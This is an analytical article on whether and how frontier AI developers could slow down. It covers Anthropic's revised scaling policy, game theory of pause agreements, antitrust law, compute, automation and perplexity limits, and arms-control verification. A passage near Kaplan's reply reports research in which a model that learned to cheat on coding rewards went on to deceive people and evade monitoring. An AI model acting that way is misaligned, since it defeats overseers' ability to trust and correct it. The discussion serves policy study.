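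The promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a blog post for the research organisation GovAI, that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then invest significantly in making the case for US government action. The exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the promise was binding. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

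Anthropic left the promise out of version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, just over three months before the June post. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and later gave feedback on the June post, said the biggest change was the move away from implied commitments to pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives the main reason in its introduction. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if one paused to add safeguards while others went ahead without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that one executive had told TIME it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

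In a post about the new version, Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons. It had proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. The company had added safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty made it hard to persuade others to act. The political climate had also turned against regulation.

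Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a US research institute, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. This is the strongest of the practical reasons, because keeping the 2023 promise to wait for safeguards could have meant stopping for years. But the promise mattered most in such a case, because a company can keep it with little delay when the safeguards are easy to build.

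Williams and Freund noted that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a halt.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. On its own, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep central records of its AI development and search them for signs of trouble, test its models' alignment, and publish the results. It recommends that the industry go much further. Every developer of such a model should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not steal or misuse it to cause a catastrophe, and that the model itself is unlikely to cause one.

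### What the policy still requires

Version 3.0's appendix on competitors still commits Anthropic to delay its work in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it can make that argument, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. So Anthropic has committed to pausing alone, but only when it can do so without losing its lead.

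The company will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can argue convincingly that the risk is contained. It must then match or exceed their safety measures before continuing. Finally, if a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost than the competitor, Anthropic commits to making a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

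None of this requires Anthropic to delay when it is in a close race with a competitor that is careless or whose safety measures it can't assess. People are most likely to want somebody to stop in that same situation.

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In April, after readers asked whether it could still pause when the appendix didn't require it to, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to do so whenever it thought a pause appropriate. By July, Anthropic had also written in the appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the commitments don't cover. This makes its intentions clearer, but considering a pause is a much weaker obligation than the one it dropped.

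The July version also has a more detailed threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also crosses it if AI capabilities improve at twice the earlier rate, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Anthropic would not count AI that only kept progress steady while other sources of progress weakened, even if progress would have been far slower without it. By November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so the company was probably close to the threshold. But crossing it would force a delay only if Anthropic also had a clear lead or all its relevant competitors had strong safety measures.

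The July version came out a month after Favaro and Clark wrote that they expected Anthropic to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same. None of the appendix's commitments covers that case. Anthropic could easily have made that expectation company policy by adding such a commitment.

Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not for GovAI, first reacted badly to version 3.0 and then warmed to it. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also thought that a pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, and could have galvanised others to act. Admitting to high risk in a report that justifies a release would not have the same effect.

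But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also valued the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, every three to six months. The company kept its existing safeguards.

They observe that under the old policy Anthropic started with a high level of future safeguards and could lower it if competitors did less. It now starts lower and goes higher if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. The two policies could lead to the same result if everyone had perfect information. But most of the time Anthropic is unsure what its competitors are doing, and the new policy then favours carrying on, where the old one favoured caution.

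Williams and Freund also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done so, and in June Amodei called for binding rules modelled on those of the US aviation regulator, with technical testing for frontier models. Williams and Freund also suggested that Anthropic promise more of what it can do alone, such as keeping a minimum number of staff on its safety goals. The collective action problem doesn't excuse leaving out such promises, because Anthropic can keep them without anyone else's cooperation.

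### A two-company example

A simple game shows why two companies, A and B, might each continue even if both would prefer to stop. Each company chooses whether to stop or continue. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stops, A gets 3 by stopping and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by stopping and 1 by continuing. Continuing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. In this situation, called the prisoner's dilemma, both continue and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had stopped.

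Now suppose that the companies agree to stop, and that an inspector catches secret continuation with probability *p*. A cheat who escapes notice still gets 4, but one who is caught gets only 1. Cheating on a partner who has stopped is then worth, on average:

4(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 4 − 3*p*

Stopping is worth 3, so it is the better choice only if *p* is greater than 1/3. With these payoffs, an inspector who missed six violations out of ten would still be good enough.

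The result depends heavily on what a secret lead is worth. If the prize is 10 instead of 4, cheating is worth 10 − 9*p*, and stopping is the better choice only if *p* is greater than 7/9, or about 78%. With a prize of 100, the inspector would have to catch about 98% of violations. If AI systems that build their own successors would let one company pull far ahead, the prize will grow as such systems get closer, and weak inspection will stop being enough, which is a reason to make an agreement early.

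Good inspection makes an agreement worth keeping, but it doesn't get one started. If A expects B to continue, A still gets 0 by stopping and 1 by continuing, so it continues, and B reasons the same way. Even with a very good inspector, then, neither company gains by stopping while the other races. For an agreement to begin, each also has to trust that the other will stop at the start.

The game gives a rough idea of how much trust they need, which better inspection can reduce but not eliminate. Suppose A believes that B will stop with probability *q*, and that A gets 0 if it stops and B doesn't. With a perfect inspector, stopping is worth 3*q* to A and continuing is worth 1, so A should stop if *q* is greater than 1/3. If the inspector catches only half of all violations, *q* has to be greater than 2/3.

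The payoffs also assume that each company would rather win alone than stop together. A company that feared losing control of its own AI might value winning alone at less than 3. It would then keep the agreement without inspections if it believed the other company would too. If it thought its own work added greatly to the danger, it might even prefer to stop while its rival continued. Anthropic's case against pausing alone assumes the opposite, that a race is safer with a careful company in it.

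### Could the companies legally agree to slow down?

Even companies that trusted each other might break US law by agreeing to stop. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever the justification. Felstead argued that a coordinated pause has the same form, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

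Even a court that weighed benefits against harms might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead thought a court might be more sympathetic to an AI pause, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who had no part in any transaction. Still, a company's lawyers would have to warn it about years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits by state attorneys general even if federal officials chose not to act.

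The legal risk would depend on how the pause was designed. Felstead discussed a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then stop work on similar models, and they all resume once they meet agreed safety standards. If each company makes its own decision under public pressure, the risk is small, because there is no agreement. A formal pact carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. To prove that an agreement existed, a plaintiff would use the features that would make a pause work, such as commitments, notification, verification and penalties.

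A pause without an agreement is therefore the safest kind legally, though Anthropic considers it the least useful. In *Brooke Group*, a 1993 case, the Supreme Court described parallel behaviour by competitors who watch one another, without any agreement, as "not in itself unlawful". A company that stopped by itself, and rivals that then decided separately to do the same, would face less legal risk than companies that had negotiated common terms. This is an argument for going first that Favaro and Clark didn't discuss.

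The legal risk may already have limited cooperation. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead suggested that the companies might have feared scrutiny from regulators.

The problem became a practical one in September 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that Amodei had asked in his essay for government help with mediation and for a narrow antitrust waiver covering certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

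On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, asking for triple damages and an injunction. They alleged that the four companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, possibly harming paying subscribers (ABC15, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Their complaint has no leaked documents and relies almost entirely on executives' public statements, so the companies can argue that similar opinions are not an agreement. Lehane's statement makes that defence harder, though working together on safety is not the same as agreeing to slow down.

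The plaintiffs did not accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns, and after *Professional Engineers* they may not need to. The plaintiffs treated Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. If courts accept that reasoning, lawyers will have good reason to tell companies not to ask for permission.

Officials and outside experts disagreed about whether to grant it. On 23 February the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which share federal antitrust enforcement, had opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors. In its reply the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, argued that joint work on AI can help competition. It proposed asking whether a collaboration harms consumers by, among other things, restricting output or suppressing innovation. Shared safety tests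 would probably pass, but a pause is designed to restrict both output and innovation.

Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September on an attempt in Congress to change the law. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, but the administration saw the request as an attempt to protect their position. The request went well beyond the narrow waiver Amodei had described in public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse and proposed other ways to organise safety talks. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether an agreed slowdown needed special protection, or whether courts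 could already tell real safety cooperation from collusion.

Felstead opposed a general exemption too, and wanted a narrow mechanism with conditions to keep it from becoming cover for ordinary collusion. The two agencies could start by explaining when they would weigh a pause's benefits instead of treating it as illegal in itself. But guidance wouldn't stop private lawsuits like the one in California. The cleanest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because companies wouldn't be conspiring if they stopped to obey the law. A legal duty would also give each American company more reason to expect the others to stop. Felstead thought this was the least likely solution in the near term.

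## What would an agreement limit, and how would the limit be measured?

Someone has to define what AI companies must stop doing, whether they slow down by agreement or because Congress orders them to. Anthropic's June post left open what would trigger a pause, what would lift it and who would decide. Since then, IFP has tried to define "pacing", Dario Amodei has proposed terms for a US law, and OpenAI's leaders have suggested limits that loosen as safety improves. A group of researchers had already drafted a treaty in 2025. These proposals limit different things, and the choice matters because a developer that can't increase one input will try to compensate by increasing another.

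### A ceiling on compute

The strictest proposal is the treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The treaty is meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do so safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states in a halt that might last for decades. The halt would begin when the agreement took effect, without a separate trigger.

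The draft would ban training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP of compute. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need the coalition's approval, and its inspectors would monitor them. Smaller runs would need no permission, and people could keep using the AI they already have.

A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is low. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 for its R1 model, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, a model that anyone can download. Under the ceiling, neither company could train such a model again. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities, and a ceiling set too high could be disastrous.

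The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format that developers commonly use for training. At half that speed, 16 chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks but take about four years to reach 10^24. So the owner of a small private cluster could carry out a training run large enough to require approval, but could hardly carry out one large enough to be banned without secretly combining many clusters.

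Compute limits alone would weaken over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same number of operations. If training became three times as efficient every year, then four years from now a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as good as one that takes 8 × 10^25 today. The draft therefore also restricts research on better algorithms for frontier AI and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. The authors want both restrictions to be as narrow as possible.

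These research rules matter more now than when Scher and colleagues wrote them. The treaty would let people keep running existing models, and by August 2026 one of those models was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. A limit on training would not stop such models from searching for better algorithms.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement and could change the thresholds. The United States and China would be its first members, and other powerful states might join later. Scher and colleagues wanted a small council so that it could act quickly. The two countries with the most advanced AI would therefore also decide when the halt could end, although each would check the other's compliance independently.

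The authors acknowledge that under the agreement people would forgo useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspections might leak sensitive information. The agreement would also create some openings for authoritarian abuse, though they expect fewer than the present race creates. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks the chance is tiny would probably find the drawbacks far too great.

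### How much compute does a frontier model need?

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed figures that make any compute threshold harder to set. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took much less. McCandlish also said that outsiders generally overestimate training compute, and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, not only more compute.

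When Anthropic supported SB 53, California's frontier AI law, it treated 10^26 FLOP as a starting point for regulation. McCandlish has since warned that this threshold could miss some very capable models, and said that relying on it had already left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. Since June the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. McCandlish also wanted regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI speeds up research.

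A ceiling would also favour the developer with the best algorithms, because that developer would get the best model from the same allowance. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. McCandlish expected a lower regulatory threshold to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because it would bring more Claude models under the rules. A hard ceiling could instead protect Anthropic's lead.

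backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on tracking large clusters, since developers outside the monitored facilities might soon have enough compute to build dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that McCandlish had spoken of most Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more. A run of 10^26 FLOP is still hard to hide, too. On the same assumptions about chip speed as before, finishing it in 100 days would take about 23,000 H100s. But a run of 10^25 would take only 2,300, and the number needed for a given capability will keep falling.

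### A threshold for automated research

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools to pace automated AI development. IFP found "pacing" too vague, since it could describe many policies, and suggested a narrower meaning. Policymakers would identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A developer that crossed a threshold would get incentives to move staff and compute out of that research.

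IFP proposed two uses for the resources the developer freed up. The developer could help more people benefit from AI, by running existing models for customers or building applications like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. It could also do research that makes further automation safer, by improving the models or making society more resilient to them.

This scheme would restrict nothing unless the automation that people fear arrives. People who expect AI research to run into bottlenecks can accept a threshold they think nobody will cross, and IFP hoped that concrete thresholds would help the two camps compromise. Even under the scheme, the industry might improve its models much faster than it does today. IFP mainly wanted to prevent jumps as large as the one with Claude Mythos from happening weekly or daily.

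It also set conditions for any such policy, which should target only serious and irreversible harms and cost little if the risks never appear. The policy shouldn't slow the spread of existing AI, put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that is easy to misuse. The draft treaty would fail several of these conditions, since it imposes large costs from the first day, whether or not the danger is real.

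The drawback of this flexibility is that IFP gave no number for the threshold. It left open whether pacing should apply to research above a certain speed or to research aimed at particular capabilities, and recommended that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, draw up guidelines. Its definition doesn't include a condition for moving staff back, though successful safety research would presumably be one. The incentives may also be too weak, because a company that expects automated research to put it far ahead of everyone else will give that up only for a very large reward.

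### A waiting period for new models

Amodei's essay of 30 November is about slowing AI development. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. In June, the company had wanted the world to have the option of a pause.

In the newsletter article *AI*, Parekh (2026) summarises the essay's five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government or licensed private testers would examine the models and could block release or further training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as supervisors do in banks. Developers would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the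 next one. The law would also set capability thresholds, and block the training or deployment of models that reached them without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei wanted the federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company obeying the law could still be sued for harm it had caused.

The newest of the five ideas is a waiting period during which a developer could not use its new model for capability research, though it could continue that research with its previous model. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. He called the wait a "control rod" for the loop in which AI builds better AI, a reference to the rods that absorb neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction from running away.

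How much time this gains depends on how much better the new model is. Suppose the new model would let researchers work 25% faster. In a 60-day wait, they would do work with the old model that would have taken 48 days with the new one, so they would lose 12 days. If the new model would have doubled their speed, they would lose 30 days. The rule therefore has little effect when progress is steady and a larger effect when each model is a big improvement on the last, which is when Amodei most wants to slow development.

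In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. A 60-day wait after each new AI model delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. The exact figures depend on a speculative forecasting model, but the delays are short because research continues during each wait with an AI model that is only slightly worse.

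Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. For two weeks after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", though it may still use it for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) noted that this wait is much shorter than the one Amodei recommended for everyone, though he said it might grow.

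Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer almost unspeakably inadequate. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants the race to stop altogether, supposed that once AI could improve itself, it might need six more generations of Claude. With a 14-day wait for each generation, the delays would total 84 days, and the previous model would keep working during each wait.

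Companies could also find ways around the terms. Somebody has to decide whether a model advances the frontier, and a company that made many small improvements might never have to wait. They also have to separate capability research from safety research, although the same work can serve both. For example, a better method for training models to follow instructions makes them safer and more useful.

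Anthropic gave up more in its other steps. It postponed pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". He explained that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company could extend the delay if its safety and security work had not progressed enough by January. The delay is a kind of pause, but it covers one stage of one model's training, and Anthropic alone decides when it ends.

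Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and began to move over 100 more. They found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems, using its own models for much of the search. Parekh adds that the company will resume the general release of new frontier models once it has improved its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse.

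### OpenAI's moving limits

OpenAI had been considering how to pace AI for some time. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed. On 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes its two principles. AI companies would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and these limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

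Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as a shared measure of progress and called it their "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, a model reads a vast amount of text and learns to guess what comes next. To calculate its perplexity, researchers give it text it hasn't seen and record the probability it gave to each word that actually followed. If those probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, then

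perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that actually come next. Multiplying the inverses of these probabilities gives 2 × 4 × 8 = 64, and the cube root of 64 is 4. The model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between four equally likely words. A lower score is better, and a model that always gave the correct next word a probability of 1 would score 1.

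Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss or cross-entropy loss. In the example, recording the three words with the model's predictions takes 1, 2 and 3 bits. The average is 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. Better predictions require fewer bits, so a better predictor can store the same text in less space. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, based his case for the measure on this link with compression. He argued that most AI techniques merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a very good compressor.

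This is plausible because good prediction takes much more than grammar. For example, understanding a mathematical proof helps in predicting its next line. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has also stayed useful while many other tests have become too easy.

Pachocki wanted developers to adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone". Altman and Brockman added that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not say where the limit should be set, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen if a company broke it. Perplexity can be used to rank models, but it can't show how far they are above people because it has no natural mark for human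 ability.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki acknowledged. Companies are hard to compare. A perplexity score doesn't show what a model can do in practice, such as break into a network, and it doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, since even a perfect model can't predict which of several reasonable words a person will choose.

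Perplexity is hard to compare across companies partly because models read text in pieces called tokens, and each company divides words differently. If one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, its perplexity on that word is 16. Another might split the word into two tokens and give each a probability of 1/4. The probability of the whole word is still 1/16, but the perplexity per token is only 4. Companies can avoid this problem by measuring per character on the same text. Larsen and colleagues thought an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test.

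### Kaplan's reply

Pachocki had published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and of one unreleased model. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the same data for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the figures go back to the first Claude model in 2023 and include three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model.

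Kaplan praised loss as a research tool, partly because it helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, and was eager to work with OpenAI on shared measures. He described Pachocki's plan as one that each company could adopt on its own, which would be legally safer than a formal pact. But he thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Pretraining loss misses much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to write code, solve scientific problems and behave as they intend, and none of this counts towards pretraining loss. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Kaplan's article, gives Anthropic's figures for several OpenAI models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index were 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had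 a lower loss of 0.876 but scored 137, below o1 and o3.

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies' models, a limit could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov was unsure it would, especially since companies unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

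Larsen and colleagues had already pointed out that companies could also game the measure by making their models look like worse predictors than they are. Their example is a model that never uses the letter Z, which could still be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity, because it would give a probability of zero to every word with a Z in it. A subtler change would also work. If the model in the earlier example gave the third word a probability of one in a million instead of 1/8, its perplexity would jump from 4 to 200, even though its other predictions were as good as before.

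An auditor would probably catch crude tricks like these. A company that changed its training data or stopped using next-token prediction as its only training objective would be harder to judge, because it might have good technical reasons for doing so.

Kaplan also raised an objection more directly related to safety, that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning. Models trained this way may learn to get rewards by cheating. 极客慢生活 cites research that Anthropic published in November 2025, in which a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring, even in situations it had not trained for. If developers relied more on such training, a rule intended to give safety researchers more time might also make their work harder.

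Lorica also notes Anthropic's concern that developers could spend the time finding better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues call such unused progress an overhang. When the limit rises, or a company breaks it, the company can apply everything it has learned at once and catch up quickly. Other limits have the same problem. Developers who move compute to safety work can move it back, and developers who wait 60 days have a better model ready when the wait ends.

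Even so, Larsen and colleagues favoured a perplexity limit, provided a reasonable third party enforced it. They thought it would gain some time and set a standard that people could improve. They preferred other ways of pacing AI, though, and suggested also limiting research on pretraining algorithms. They found it plausible that reinforcement learning could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. In that case the limit would come too late to prevent the development Anthropic most fears.

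### Compute, capability or automation?

| Proposal | Activity limited | Measure | Trigger | Release | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research that advances frontier AI | FLOP and number of chips | None; applies from the start | People can build superintelligence safely | Council led by the US and China |
| IFP | Risky automated AI research | Not yet chosen | Crossing a threshold | Not defined | Not defined; CAISI would write guidelines |
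| Amodei's waiting period | Using a new model to improve the next | Days since training | A significantly more capable model | 60 to 90 days pass | US law; Anthropic itself for its 14-day version |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | Training and deployment | Capability, safety and security | Capability outpaces safety | Safety and security catch up | Government or licensed testers |
| Altman and Brockman | Building more capable models | Perplexity and other measures | Reaching a limit | Adequate safeguards | Not named |

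Only the waiting period has a release condition that nobody can dispute, but it ends whether or not anyone has learned how to make the model safe. The other conditions are closer to the purpose of a slowdown, but the judge has to decide much more under them.

Compute is the easiest thing to limit in advance, because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts. But a compute limit does not account for better algorithms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who preferred perplexity because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Perplexity reflects more efficient pretraining, and developers can track it during a run, but it does not measure improvements made after pretraining.

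Tests of the finished model capture improvements from every source, but by then the developer has already built the model and may be using it internally. The result also depends on which tests people choose. According to the online reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's capability index draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. To agree on a capability limit, companies would first have to agree on a set of tests, then keep replacing them as models mastered them.

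The share of research that AI does by itself is closest to what Anthropic warned about in June, but it is a weak measure of other dangers, because a model could help somebody make a biological weapon without doing any AI research. The share is also a poor guide to speed. If AI does its part of the work ten times faster than people, then by Amdahl's law increasing its share from 50% to 55% raises the overall pace from 1.8 to 2.0 times the original. Increasing the share from 90% to 95% raises the pace from 5.3 to 6.9 times the original, a gain about ten times as large. A small error in measuring the share would therefore matter much more near full automation, where a threshold is most likely to be.

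A workable agreement would probably have to combine these measures, using compute to decide which projects need attention, then capability and automation to decide whether those projects may continue. Kaplan also wanted more than one measure, including a model's overall capability after all its training and its tendency to evade monitoring. Automation may be the hardest to measure fairly. The best estimate so far comes from Anthropic, which supplied the records and had Claude do the grading. Rivals could hardly accept a limit based on such a figure unless someone else produced it.

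## Could anyone check that a developer had really slowed down?

Anthropic wrote in June that verifying a slowdown was not necessarily impossible, and gave one example, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987. The treaty banned both countries' ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each government gave the other a list of its missiles and launchers and their locations. By the June 1991 deadline, they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

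Inspectors first visited the listed sites to count what was there. They watched crews burn, crush or blow up the missiles, and for thirteen years they could come back at short notice to check that none had returned. Each country could make 20 of these visits a year at first and 10 a year by the end. Up to 30 inspectors also lived beside one missile factory in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, and checked what left through the gate. Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a legal long-range missile with a very similar first stage. The Americans installed an X-ray scanner that let inspectors distinguish the two without dismantling a missile.

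The inspections ended on schedule in May 2001, but the treaty stayed in force for another eighteen years. In 2014 US officials publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which they later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. American intelligence believed it had detected a violation, but most of the American evidence was secret and no outside body could rule on the dispute. Inspectors no longer had the right to visit, so neither country could verify what the other was doing. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

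Anthropic said such regimes took decades to build. The INF Treaty took only six years from the opening of talks to signature, but the United States and the Soviet Union had been arguing about inspections for much longer. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins with the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Khrushchev would accept three inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven. That summer the two sides gave up on a complete ban and outlawed nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could monitor from outside the other's territory. Underground tests remained legal and went on for decades. An AI agreement could easily shrink in the same way, to cover the largest data centres and leave out research on better algorithms.

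### Three differences from missiles

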